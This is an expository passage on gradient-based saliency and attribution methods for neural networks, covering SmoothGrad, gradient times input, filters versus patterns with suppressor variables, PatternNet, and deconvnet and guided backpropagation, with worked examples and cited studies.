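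Rankings in a SmoothGrad-Squared map can still reverse, but for a different reason. Suppose the output is 1 − ReLU(1 − x1) + 0.3x2, with x1 = 2. The squared score of x2 is 0.09 at every noise level. The score of x1 rises from 0.02 at σ = 0.5 to 0.16 at σ = 1, overtaking x2, because stronger noise more often pushes x1 below 1, where the output depends on it. The paper's practical warning that a SmoothGrad map is incomplete without its noise level is therefore sound, even though the paper's formula is not.

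The paper proposes two remedies. The first chooses σ separately for each image by finding the filter that best matches the network's spectrum. In practice, the user computes squared maps at many noise levels, adds up the scores in each map, multiplies each total by σ^(5/2), and picks the level with the largest product. The second, SpectralLens, averages squared maps over noise levels spread evenly from zero to a maximum.

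The researchers tested both on 10,000 ImageNet photographs by inserting and deleting single pixels in order of their saliency scores. A good map has a high insertion score and a low deletion score. For a vision transformer, plain SmoothGrad scored 0.230 for insertion and 0.213 for deletion. Squaring the gradients at the usual noise level raised insertion to 0.375 but barely changed deletion, at 0.209. Choosing σ by the rule raised insertion to 0.412 and lowered deletion to 0.170, and SpectralLens had the best deletion score, 0.149. For ResNet-50, however, the usual noise level had the best deletion score of the three squared maps, at 0.157, against 0.169 for SpectralLens and 0.187 for the rule.

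The rule would make maps easier to compare by giving researchers a common setting, but that setting is harder to defend as correct because the rule depends on the flawed formula for squared gradients. For x + 0.1 sin(100x), the rule gives no setting, since the mean squared gradient stays at 51 while σ^(5/2) keeps growing. SpectralLens is easier to justify as an average over noise levels, although the user still has to choose the maximum noise level. The experiments needed about 256 copies per image, five times the usual number.

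### Does a map of the blurred model explain the original?

Methods that smooth a map explain a substitute for the model. Mehrpanah and colleagues define the "explanation gap" as the squared distance between the gradients of the original model and the substitute, summed over the data. A vanilla gradient map has no gap. Because most methods never construct their substitute, the group estimates the gap from the change in expected frequency. SmoothGrad lowered the expected frequency from 0.263 to 0.247 for ResNet-50 and from 0.222 to 0.221 for a vision transformer. In the small networks of the previous section, it lowered the expected frequency by about 0.1 with ReLUs but by less than 0.01 with softplus.

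The estimate is a good measure of how much grain a method removes but a poor measure of faithfulness. Rotating a map by 90 degrees doesn't change its expected frequency, so a rotated map would have no gap even though it highlights the wrong pixels. The small changes for the two large networks suggest that much of their grain is shared by all the noisy copies. SmoothGrad can't remove such grain, just as it can't remove the linear model's checkerboard from the previous section.

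The result of Agarwal and colleagues supports a more favourable view of the substitute. If the expected SmoothGrad map is the best linear fit to the original model's outputs at noisy inputs, it does describe the original model, but for changes of a particular kind and size. For the rippling function, when x rises from 0 to 0.5, the output rises by 0.47. The SmoothGrad slope of 1 predicts a rise of 0.5, while the gradient at zero, which is 11, predicts 5.5. When x rises from 0 to only 0.01, the output rises by 0.094. The gradient's prediction of 0.11 is then close, and SmoothGrad's prediction of 0.01 is far too small.

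Even the best linear fit may be poor. With σ = 0.05, a line of slope 1 accounts for only a third of the variance in the rippling function's output, but with σ = 0.5 it accounts for 98%. A user can check the fit for a real network by adding fresh noise to the input and comparing the actual outputs with the map's predictions. If the predictions are poor, the map is an accurate gradient of the blurred model but is of little use for predicting the effect of any particular change to the input.

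The kind of change made to the input matters as much as its size. SmoothGrad adds independent noise to every pixel, which is unlike most differences between real photographs, and the network may never have been trained on images with such noise. A map could therefore describe the network's behaviour on noisy images very well and still be a poor guide to how it classifies clean ones.

Averaging can also hide the kind of exploitable weakness described in the previous section. The functions x and x + 0.1 sin(100x) have practically the same expected SmoothGrad value for σ = 0.05, but only the second has a ripple that an attacker could exploit. VarGrad is 0 for the first function and 50 for the second. It uses the same gradients as SmoothGrad, so a user who has computed one map can show the other beside it with almost no extra computation.

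## Gradient times input as a measure of contribution

SmoothGrad averages derivatives, so its scores are still sensitivities. A simple way to estimate contributions instead is to multiply each derivative by the value of its feature:

score_i = x_i × ∂f/∂x_i

In the rent model, gradient times input gives the exact contributions, 500 euros for the floor and 20 for the terrace. The same is true of any linear model, because setting a feature to zero removes exactly its weight times its value from the output. Changing a feature's units doesn't affect the product, because the value and the derivative change by reciprocal factors.

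For other models, Shrikumar and colleagues described the product of gradient and input as a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the feature were set to zero. Like the gradient itself, this estimate is affected by saturation, since a feature with a derivative of zero gets a score of zero whatever its value.

### Why the products sum to the logit

In a ReLU network without biases, the gradient-times-input products for a class add up exactly to its logit. Srinivas and Fleuret prove this by considering how the logit changes when the whole input is scaled up or down.

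1. Multiply every feature by a positive number k. Without biases, every sum in the first hidden layer also grows by the factor k. Since ReLU(kt) = k ReLU(t), so do the outputs of that layer, and the same holds for each later layer. Therefore f(kx) = k f(x).
2. Differentiate both sides with respect to k. The right side gives f(x). By the chain rule, the left side gives the sum of x_i × ∂f/∂x_i, with the derivatives taken at kx.
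3. Set k = 1. The result is Σ x_i × ∂f/∂x_i = f(x).

The small network from the first section has no biases. At the input (2, 1), the gradient for class A is (−1, 3), so the products are (−2, 3) and sum to A's logit of 1. For B, the products computed in an earlier section are (4, 4) and sum to 8.

The products can add up to the correct total even when individual products are wrong. Setting x2 to 0 lowers A's logit from 1 to −2, a drop of 3, as x2's product predicts. But setting x1 to 0 leaves the logit at 1, although x1's product is −2. As x1 falls from 2, the logit first rises to 2. Then h2 switches off at x1 = 1, and the logit falls back to 1. The gradient at the starting point can't reflect that switch.

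*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* tested such predictions by setting random groups of features to zero and comparing the change in the output with the group's total score. For a small tanh network on handwritten digits, gradient times input matched the effect of removing single pixels better than other gradient-based methods. For Inception V3, all gradient-based methods, including gradient times input, were poor at predicting even the sign of a contribution.

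### What biases change

With biases, the proof still works if the biases grow by the factor k along with the input. The total then has a second part:

f(x) = Σ x_i × ∂f/∂x_i + Σ b_j × ∂f/∂b_j

The products account for only the first sum. In the rent model they add up to 520 euros, and the remaining 300 is the constant. A deep network has a bias at almost every unit, and batch normalization adds more by subtracting stored averages. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that the biases from batch normalization are often much larger than the explicit ones. In an ordinary image classifier, the sum of the products can therefore be far from the logit.

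The basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation divides each unit's score among its inputs in proportion to what each added to the unit's sum. In a ReLU network, this rule gives the same scores as gradient times input if the bias counts as part of that sum.

### Moving the zero point

Although the product doesn't depend on a feature's units, it does depend on where the feature's scale has its zero. Suppose someone recodes the inputs of the small network by subtracting 1 from both, so that (2, 1) becomes (1, 0). To keep the function the same, the first layer needs new biases:

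h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h3 = ReLU(−x1 − 1)

The three sums are still 3, 1 and −2, so the logits and gradients are unchanged. But the products for A are now −1 × 1 = −1 and 3 × 0 = 0, so the score for x2 has dropped from 3 to 0. The products sum to −1, and the new bias in h1 contributes the other 2 of A's logit.

In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tried this on MNIST digits. Their first network had three layers of 1,024 ReLUs and took pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The second had the same weights but took values from −1 to 0, with biases adjusted to compensate. Both were 98.3% accurate and gave the same output for every digit.

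Vanilla gradients, guided backpropagation and PatternNet (a method based on how the data vary) each produced the same maps for both networks. For methods that divide up the output, the researchers also tried a second shift, which added a checkerboard pattern to every image.

| Method | Subtracting 1 from every pixel | Adding a checkerboard |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Map changed | Map changed |
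| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Map changed | Map changed |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | Map changed | Map changed |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | Same map | Map changed |
| PatternAttribution | Same map | Same map |

For gradient times input, the first shift nearly reverses which pixels can appear in the map. The black background always scores zero when pixel values range from 0 to 1, while the white strokes of the digit always score zero when they range from −1 to 0. SmoothGrad doesn't fix this, because the average of the products over noisy copies still depends on which pixel value is zero.

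The group also designed a shift to make the map show a cat. They divided a drawing of a cat by the gradient for one digit, pixel by pixel, and chose the shift that would move the digit's pixel values to the result. Multiplying those values by the gradient then reproduces the drawing. They limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction to keep the digit visible, and the map still showed a cat.

Kindermans and colleagues conclude that a reliable method should give both networks the same map. A defender of gradient times input can reply that the two maps make different comparisons, one with a black image and the other with a white one. That describes the calculation fairly, but it helps only users who know what zero represents in their data. Often the zero comes from a preprocessing step that nobody chose with explanations in mind.

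The checkerboard result for Integrated Gradients with a black baseline is less damaging than it looks, because the baseline was a uniform image set to the lowest pixel value, which no longer represents black once a checkerboard is added to the data. Adding the same checkerboard to the baseline keeps its difference from the images, and therefore the map, unchanged.

### Black balls and copied edges

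Smilkov and colleagues describe a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If black is coded as 0, the product of gradient and input is zero at every pixel of the ball, even if the class score depends strongly on those pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation has the same problem, which *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) calls "an obvious sign of bias".

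Multiplying by the input can also copy the photograph into the map. If every pixel has a derivative of 0.5, the gradient map is a uniform gray, but the product map is a dimmer copy of the photograph. Even random derivatives would leave many outlines visible, because dark areas would stay dark. Shrikumar and colleagues wrote that the multiplication can substantially improve saliency maps, although they preferred their own method, DeepLIFT. Smilkov and colleagues found that multiplying tends to make maps simpler and sharper, but couldn't tell how much of the sharpness came from the photograph. A sharp outline in such a map is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that outline.

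### When zero means something

The best reply to these objections is that the product makes sense when an input of zero means that something is absent. This is true of a house's floor area, the count of a substructure in a molecule, and the pixels of an MNIST digit, where black means no ink. For one-hot DNA inputs, the product keeps only the derivative for the base that is present. In a photograph, however, black is a colour like any other and doesn't mean that anything is absent.

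Gradient times input is not very informative for temperature, which has no useful zero for most purposes. Suppose a model predicts a monthly heating bill, in euros, as 200 − 8 × the outdoor temperature in degrees Celsius. At 5 °C the bill is 160 and the product of gradient and input is −40. In Fahrenheit the temperature is 41 degrees and the derivative is about −4.44, so the product is about −182 for the same bill.

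An explicit reference r solves this problem:

score_i = (x_i − r_i) × ∂f/∂x_i

With a reference of 20 °C, or 68 °F, the score is 120 euros on both scales, which is the extra cost of the cold compared with a mild month. Shifting the data also leaves the scores unchanged, as long as the reference shifts with it. But the scores still depend on which reference is chosen. With a mid-gray reference, for example, the map can show the black ball but not a mid-gray one. Sarpong and Commey note that many gradient methods use a reference of all zeros, and they want researchers to report such choices.

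### Scores for the words of a text

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient therefore has one derivative for each number in each embedding. To get one score per token, researchers usually multiply each number by its derivative and add up the results, which is the dot product of embedding and gradient:

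score of token i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

For an embedding of (2, −1) and a gradient of (1, 3), the score is 2 − 3 = −1. Some researchers instead take the length of the vector of products, as in *GlobEnc* (2022). That gives √13, or about 3.6, and loses the sign.

Scoring tokens by the dot product of gradient and input, instead of by the length of the gradient, can reverse their ranking. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) show a film review in which the token "eastwood" has the highest score by length and the lowest by dot product. To find out which methods can be trusted, they added artificial tokens to some of the training texts and had those tokens determine the label. The models learned to use these tokens almost perfectly, so a good method had to rank them first. Details such as the choice between dot product and length could greatly affect how well a method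 did.

The summation property largely fails in transformers. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) identifies two causes. One is layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a set of values and divides by their standard deviation. Multiplying all the values by k leaves its output unchanged, so f(kx) = f(x) whatever layers follow. Differentiating with respect to k, as in the earlier proof, then gives a total of zero instead of f(x), though in practice the total is not exactly zero because the divisor includes a small constant. The other cause is attention, which multiplies tokens by weights that also depend on the tokens.

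Ali and colleagues propose treating the attention weights and the divisor as constants in the backward pass, then computing gradient times input. This restores the sum apart from biases and similar terms, and their version outperformed existing methods on most of their tasks. But the scores are no longer based on the model's true derivatives.

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, tested the unmodified product on the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They replaced the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens with zeros and recorded the probability of the correct next token. They then did the reverse, keeping only those tokens. The table gives the difference between the two results, so higher is better. The three tasks were completing factual statements (Known 1000), answering questions about a passage (SQuAD) and judging film reviews (IMDb).

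| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient times input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Average attention weights | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

Gradient times input did clearly better than random scores only on SQuAD, where Integrated Gradients still scored twice as high. This is a poor result, since the test should suit the method: the test and the method both use the zero embedding as their reference.

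Huang and Chan (2026) report a more favourable result in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. They kept or removed tokens at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be kept, and adjusted the scores so that every method kept the same number of tokens on average. In the test of whether the kept tokens were enough to preserve the model's output, gradient times input averaged 0.504 for Llama, against 0.427 for random scores. For Mistral, a model of similar size, the figures were 0.467 and 0.365. Gradient times input was the only method among the top three for both models.

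However, multiplying the gradient by the embedding gave only a tiny lead over the plain gradient, which averaged 0.500 and 0.467. In the opposite test, which removed the high-scoring tokens, gradient times input beat random scores for Llama but not for Mistral, where it averaged 0.493 against 0.499. Most methods also beat random scores only when at least half of the tokens remained, so it is doubtful that they reliably identify the few words that matter most.

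The two studies' results are more alike on individual tasks than their overall results suggest. For Llama, both found the product close to random on IMDb and clearly better than random on questions about a passage, where the answer often depends on a few words. Their results differ on whether multiplying by the input helps with such questions. On SQuAD, the plain gradient did worse than random scores, but on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Huang and Chan found it as good as the product.

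## Filters and patterns in linear models

Even a linear model, whose gradient is its weights, can give a large weight to a feature that carries no information about the quantity the model predicts.

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, show this with two features. A target y and an unrelated noise e produce the data:

x = y(1, 0) + e(1, 1)

The first feature is therefore x1 = y + e, and the second is x2 = e. They could be two microphones, one recording a voice and traffic, the other only the traffic. A linear model recovers y exactly if its weights w pass the signal at full strength, so w·(1, 0) = 1, and cancel the noise, so w·(1, 1) = 0. The only solution is w = (1, −1). For y = 1 and e = 2, the input is (3, 2) and the output is 3 − 2 = 1.

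The gradient is (1, −1) everywhere, so a map of absolute values shows both features as equally bright. Yet x2 alone is useless for predicting y. If y and e have the same variance, the best linear model using only x1 accounts for half the variance in y, while x1 and x2 together account for all of it. SmoothGrad also returns (1, −1), and gradient times input gives scores of 3 and −2.

The weight vector is a filter because it extracts y from the data. The term e(1, 1) is the distractor, the part of the data unrelated to y. Statisticians call a feature like x2 a suppressor variable.

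### Deriving the pattern

The pattern is the direction in which the data vary when y varies. To find it, write the data as x = ay + r and require the remainder r to be uncorrelated with y. Taking the covariance of both sides with y gives cov[x, y] = a var(y), so

a = cov[x, y] / var(y)

In the example, x1 = y + e has covariance var(y) with y, and x2 = e has covariance zero with y. The pattern is therefore (1, 0), which correctly marks x1 as the only feature that contains the signal.

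If the noise lies along another direction (d1, d2), the two conditions on the weights give w1 = 1 and w2 = −d1/d2. Changing the noise direction therefore changes the weight vector but not the pattern.

| Noise direction | Weights | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 2) | (1, −0.5) | (1, 0) |
| (2, 1) | (1, −2) | (1, 0) |
| (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

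Turning the signal instead changes the pattern but not the direction of the weights. If the noise stays at (1, 1) and the signal lies along (3, 1), the pattern becomes (3, 1) and the weights shrink to (0.5, −0.5). In this example, the direction of the gradient depends only on the noise.

Subtraction works only for noise that the features share. If every feature has its own independent noise of equal variance and there is no distractor, the best weights point along the signal, so the filter and pattern have the same direction. Most data contain both shared and independent noise. For example, if x1 and x2 each contain e plus their own independent noise with the same variance as e, the best weights are proportional to (1, −0.5).

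### Where the distinction came from

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) distinguished filters from patterns in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Brain researchers often train a linear classifier to tell two mental states apart, and many then interpreted large weights as a sign that the corresponding brain regions were involved. In the paper's example, someone building a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate needs accurate predictions, which the filter provides. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know where the brain activity is, and relying on the filter could lead to cutting the wrong tissue.

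Their main theorem converts any linear filter into its pattern. For a model with one output, it is

a = Σw / var(w·x)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. Each entry of a is the slope of a regression line that predicts one feature from the model's output. In the two-feature example, if y and e have variance 1, Σ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Multiplying them by (1, −1) gives 2 − 1 = 1 and 1 − 1 = 0, which is the pattern again.

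A suppressor's weight can even be the largest in the model. In one of the paper's examples, two classes differ only in their average value of x1, but the noise in x1 and x2 is correlated. The correlation with the class label is 0.83 for x1 and 0.04 for x2. The best linear classifier reaches 0.92 by giving x2 twice the weight of x1.

The group then simulated 100 datasets with 64 measurement channels, in which a distractor partly overlapped the signal. The weights of a logistic regression correlated at only 0.44 with the true signal pattern. Penalties on large weights, which people often expect to make a model easier to interpret, raised this to 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the penalty. Converting the weights to patterns raised the correlations to between 0.96 and 0.99. All the filters had large weights in a corner of the grid that contained only the distractor, and these weights were consistent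 enough across datasets to be statistically significant.

Real recordings gave a similar result. The group extracted five components of the brain's alpha rhythm from scalp electrodes on a person resting with closed eyes. A single electrical source in the brain should explain each component's spread over the scalp fairly well. Sources fitted to the patterns gave correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, but those fitted to the filters gave only 0.27 to 0.56. The filters also varied sharply between neighbouring electrodes, while the patterns were smooth. This suggests another source of grain in gradient maps of photographs, since cancelling noise shared by neighbouring pixels requires weights of opposite sign.

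A pattern can give a high score to a feature that the model ignores. Haufe and colleagues show that, for a model fitted by ordinary least squares, the pattern is proportional to each feature's covariance with the target, which can be computed without a model. Suppose the two-feature data also include a third feature, x3, equal to y plus some independent noise. The best model still recovers y as x1 − x2 and gives x3 a weight of zero. But the pattern is (1, 0, 1), so x3 scores as high as x1.

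### PatternNet

In a deep network, each unit computes a weighted sum and so has its own filter. Kindermans and colleagues estimate a pattern for every unit and use them in the backward pass. They argue that an explanation method should at least be right for a linear model, and that the gradient, deconvnet and guided backpropagation fail this test because they return the weights.

To compare estimates of a unit's signal, the group needed a measure of quality. Let y now stand for the weighted sum w·x going into the unit, and S(x) for an estimate of the part of the unit's input that carries y. The measure is

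ρ(S) = 1 − max_v corr(w·x, v·(x − S(x)))

The measure ρ tests how well the best linear function v can still predict y after the estimated signal is subtracted from the input. It equals 1 minus the correlation between that prediction and y, so it is 1 if the remainder contains nothing about y. In the two-feature example, assuming that the signal lies along the weights gives the estimate (y/2, −y/2), which leaves y/2 + e in both features. If y and e have equal variances, this remainder has a correlation of 0.45 with y, so ρ is 0.55. The pattern's estimate is (y, 0), which leaves only e in both features, so ρ is 1.

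A ReLU complicates the estimate. When the unit is inactive, its output is zero whatever the noise does, so the weights need to cancel only the noise that occurs when the unit is active. Kindermans and colleagues therefore fit separate patterns for active and inactive cases. For the active case, the formula is

a₊ = c / (w·c), where c = E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y]

Here E₊ is the average over inputs that activate the unit. PatternNet runs the usual backward pass with a₊ in place of the weights. PatternAttribution, which scores contributions, uses the product of w and a₊ instead.

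The group tested this on a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet. They fitted the patterns on half of the training images, which took three to four hours on four graphics processors, and measured ρ on 50,000 held-out images. The weights did somewhat better than random directions in the first layer but hardly better in the higher layers. The fitted patterns did much better throughout, which is unsurprising because the group derived them by optimising this measure. The weights' low scores are stronger evidence that, in a real network, the filter is a poor guide to what a unit detects.

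In a second test, the researchers replaced 9-by-9-pixel patches with their average colour, starting with the highest-scoring patches, and recorded how fast the network's confidence fell. Confidence fell fastest, by a large margin, with the separate patterns for active and inactive units. A simpler version with one pattern per unit did worse than the weights, even though it had matched the separate patterns on ρ in almost all convolutional layers. A good ρ for each unit therefore doesn't guarantee a good map for the whole network.

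### Tests with suppressor variables

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example of a suppressor. A blood marker indicates a disease, and its normal level differs between men and women, but the disease is equally common in both. A model given the patient's sex can subtract the normal level for that sex and diagnose more accurately. A clinician who sees that sex has a large weight may wrongly conclude that it is a risk factor.

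One study compared explanation methods on linear classifiers of synthetic 8-by-8-pixel images in which the pixels related to the class were known. For the clearest data, the pattern methods almost always ranked related pixels above unrelated ones. LIME did so only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among maps of single images, PatternNet and PatternAttribution did best, followed by the plain gradient, which did better than layer-wise relevance propagation. The benchmark favours patterns because it counts a pixel as correct if it is associated with the class, and patterns estimate that association. The study also found that PatternNet's maps of single images closely matched its average map and barely resembled the images they were supposed to explain.

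In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived exact formulas for a two-feature classification problem. If the noise in the features has standard deviations s1 and s2 and correlation c, the best classifier's weight on the suppressor is −c × s1/s2 times its weight on the informative feature. For c = 0.8 and variances of 0.8 and 0.5, one of the paper's settings, the two weights are almost equal in size. Gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients and the usual forms of the Shapley value all give the suppressor a non-zero score, while the pattern gives it exactly zero. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that real suppressors are rarely completely unrelated to the target, and that the correct score is then unclear.

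### Patterns for non-linear models

In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) extended patterns to non-linear models with a two-step method called PatternLocal.

1. Fit a linear model to the network's behaviour around the input, for example with LIME or the gradient.
2. Compute the pattern of that linear model from the training data, giving more weight to examples close to the input.

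The second step uses the linear model's output and not the true labels, since labels would explain the task instead of the network.

The paper's example has two signals, s1 and s2, and a distractor d, all independent. The features are x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d and x3 = d, and the class depends on whether s1 and s2 have the same sign. The function (x1 − x3)(x2 + x3) equals s1 × s2, so its sign classifies every case correctly. Its gradient is (s2, s1, s1 − s2). For s1 = 2 and s2 = −1, this is (−1, 2, 3), so the suppressor x3 has the largest derivative. The pattern is proportional to (−1, 2, 0).

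Gjølbye and colleagues state that this result holds for any weighting that depends only on distance, but their calculation uses the covariances of the whole dataset. Within a very small neighbourhood, the data spread about equally in all directions, so the pattern becomes proportional to the gradient again. If the signals and the distractor are normally distributed with variance 1, and the weighting is a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the pattern is proportional to (−1, 3, 2), so x3 still scores two-thirds as much as x2. The neighbourhood must be wide enough to preserve the correlations in the data, which limits how local the explanation can be.

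In tests on synthetic images of simple shapes, PatternLocal beat the other explanation methods on two non-linear tasks. But when the shapes could move and rotate and the background noise was correlated, it was no better than edge detectors, which do not use the network. The researchers tuned every method's settings using the correct maps for separate images, which users of a real classifier don't have. PatternLocal needs representative training data in which the same position has a similar meaning from one example to the next. Brain scans are more likely to meet this requirement than ordinary photographs.

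### What counts as important?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, hold that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical association with the target. They call this the "statistical association property" and argue that people already assume it when they look at an explanation. For example, a radiologist may distrust a model if its map highlights tissue unrelated to cancer, even if the model is correctly using that tissue to remove noise.

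The opposing view is that an explanation of a model should describe the model. In the two-feature example, raising x2 from 2 to 3 while x1 stays at 3 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so a score of zero for x2 would hide the model's dependence on it. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) discuss a similar conflict, without mentioning suppressors, in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, which compares two versions of the Shapley value. The interventional version changes features independently of one another. The conditional version accounts for what known features reveal about the others, so it can give a nonzero score to a feature the model never receives. In their study of mortality, body mass index got a nonzero conditional score although the model didn't use it, because it is correlated with features that the model did use.

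Researchers disagree about which version is better in general. Sarpong and Commey cite Janzing and colleagues, who recommend the interventional version for almost all purposes, and Aas and colleagues, who object that this version evaluates the model on combinations of features that never occur. Neither version gives a suppressor a score of zero. In the two-feature example, if y and e are standard normal, the interventional scores at (3, 2) are 3 and −2, and the conditional scores are 1.25 and −0.25.

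Haufe and colleagues question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. The output x1 − x2 equals y, so across real data it is statistically independent of x2. If the traffic gets louder, both microphones record the change and the output stays the same. A change in x2 affects the output only if x1 doesn't change with it, as would happen if the second microphone failed. With x2 stuck at zero, the output would be 3 instead of 1, an error that can be predicted from the weights but not from the pattern.

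The association requirement is also hard to apply to non-linear problems. In the PatternLocal example, neither x1 nor x2 is associated with the class by itself, because the class depends on whether two signals have the same sign. Applied strictly, the requirement would exclude x1, x2 and the suppressor. Counting features that become informative in combination with others would restore x1 and x2, but also the suppressor. Wilming, Budding and their colleagues recognise that information can lie in the relationships between features, and they leave a suitable definition to future work.

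Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the application. They trained a model to predict loan defaults and let applicants "improve" their highest-ranked features by setting them to the average. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. This is almost guaranteed for a linear model, because the interventional score is the change this replacement causes. In a second experiment, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional ranking found more of those genes. Their model tended to select one gene from each correlated group, so spreading credit across the group helped recover causal genes the model had left out.

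The same division applies to filters and patterns:

| Practical question | What answers it | Answer for x2 in the two-feature example |
|---|---|---|
| How would the output change if only this input changed, for example through a faulty sensor or an attack? | Weight or gradient | It would change |
| Could a developer remove this input from the model without losing accuracy? | Weight | No |
| Does this feature contain information about the target by itself? | Pattern | No |
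| Does the model's output vary with this feature across real data? | Pattern | No |
| Would changing this feature in the world change the target? | Neither; this requires causal knowledge | No, because e does not affect y |

Some questions need both the filter and the pattern. Haufe and colleagues describe a regulator who finds that a hiring model gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be using sex to predict performance, or it may be correcting another measurement for a difference between men and women that has nothing to do with performance. In a linear model, a large weight with a pattern entry of zero indicates the second case, since the scores are then uncorrelated with sex. If the pattern entry is not zero, the scores differ on average between men and women, and the regulator has to find out why.

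## How deconvnet and guided backpropagation change the backward pass

Deconvnet and guided backpropagation change the backward pass only at each ReLU. They keep the network's weights, unlike PatternNet, which replaces them in the backward pass. Changing the ReLU step turns the scattered dots of a vanilla gradient map into crisp outlines, but the result is no longer the model's gradient.

### Three rules for a ReLU

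Let t be the sum going into a ReLU on the forward pass, and R the backward signal arriving from the layers ahead. The three methods pass on the following signals:

true gradient: R if t > 0, otherwise 0
deconvnet: R if R > 0, otherwise 0
guided backpropagation: R if t > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0

| Unit | Arriving signal | True gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
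| Active | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Inactive | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Inactive | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) describes the difference in terms of which layers determine whether a unit's signal passes. In ordinary backpropagation, the layers below the unit do, because they determine t. In deconvnet, the layers above do, and in guided backpropagation, both do.

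Maps with the same method name can still be calculated differently. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* tried two variants of each modified rule, applying it either to every ReLU in the network or only to those in convolutional layers.

### Deconvnet and its switches

Zeiler and Fergus used deconvnet in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to find out what the units inside a trained image classifier respond to. They did this by projecting a unit's activity back to the pixels.

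1. Run the network on an image, choose a unit, and set all other values in its layer to zero.
2. Unpool, which means undoing the max-pooling as far as possible.
3. Rectify, which means setting negative values to zero.
4. Filter, which means applying the layer's convolution weights in reverse to spread each value over the positions below it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each earlier layer, down to the image.

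Undoing max-pooling requires the position of each maximum, which the pooled output doesn't include. Deconvnet therefore stores each position during the forward pass, in a variable called a switch. If a group contains 1, 5, 2 and 0, the pooling layer outputs 5 and the switch records the second position. A backward signal of 0.7 then becomes 0, 0.7, 0 and 0.

As Simonyan and colleagues noted, ordinary backpropagation sends the gradient to the same position. It also reverses a convolution in the same way, so the ReLU rule is the main difference between the two methods. Zeiler and Fergus rectified the signal because a ReLU's output is never negative, so a reconstruction of that output should not be negative either. This makes sense for a reconstruction, but a gradient is a rate of change, which can be negative even when the unit's output is positive.

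Deconvnet ignores which ReLUs were active, so it depends heavily on the switches for information about the particular image. Zeiler and Fergus had already seen this in *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013), where the projected images contained many of the photograph's edges with max-pooling but had no discernible structure with average pooling, which has no switches.

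For each group of units that share the same weights, Zeiler and Fergus projected the nine strongest responses in a set of photographs. Units in the second layer responded to corners and edges, those in the third to textures such as mesh, and those in the fifth to whole objects such as keyboards. The projections also showed that one group in the fifth layer was responding to grass in the background of image patches that otherwise seemed to have little in common.

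Zeiler and Fergus also used the images to improve a network. The second-layer projections of a leading classifier contained artefacts caused by the first layer's stride of 4. The first layer's weights, which researchers can view directly, covered very fine and very coarse patterns but few in between. They reduced the stride to 2 and the width of the filters from 11 pixels to 7. The new network's top five guesses missed the correct class for 16.5% of validation images, compared with 18.1% for their copy of the original. The new network also had denser connections in its middle layers, so the changes to the early layers may not explain the whole improvement. The images helped them find a design flaw, which is a different task from explaining why a network chose a class.

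### Guided backpropagation for networks without pooling

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, replaced max-pooling with convolutions of stride 2 without losing accuracy on small photographs. Without max-pooling, their networks had no switches. Deconvnet could still show what the first three layers of their ImageNet network had learned, but produced no sharp, recognisable structure for higher layers. They explained that a lower unit responds to roughly one pattern, which the weights alone can reveal, while a higher unit responds to many different patterns, so a projection from it needs information from a particular image.

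Guided backpropagation uses the pattern of active and inactive ReLUs in place of deconvnet's switches. It also applies deconvnet's rule to block signals from units that reduce the activity of the unit being explained.

To compare the methods, the researchers replaced the strides in their trained network with max-pooling, which gave them switches to use or leave out. They judged all the results by eye. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with or without switches, while deconvnet failed completely without them. Adding the pooling only after training might have put deconvnet at a disadvantage, so they also tested a network trained with max-pooling. Guided backpropagation again gave cleaner images.

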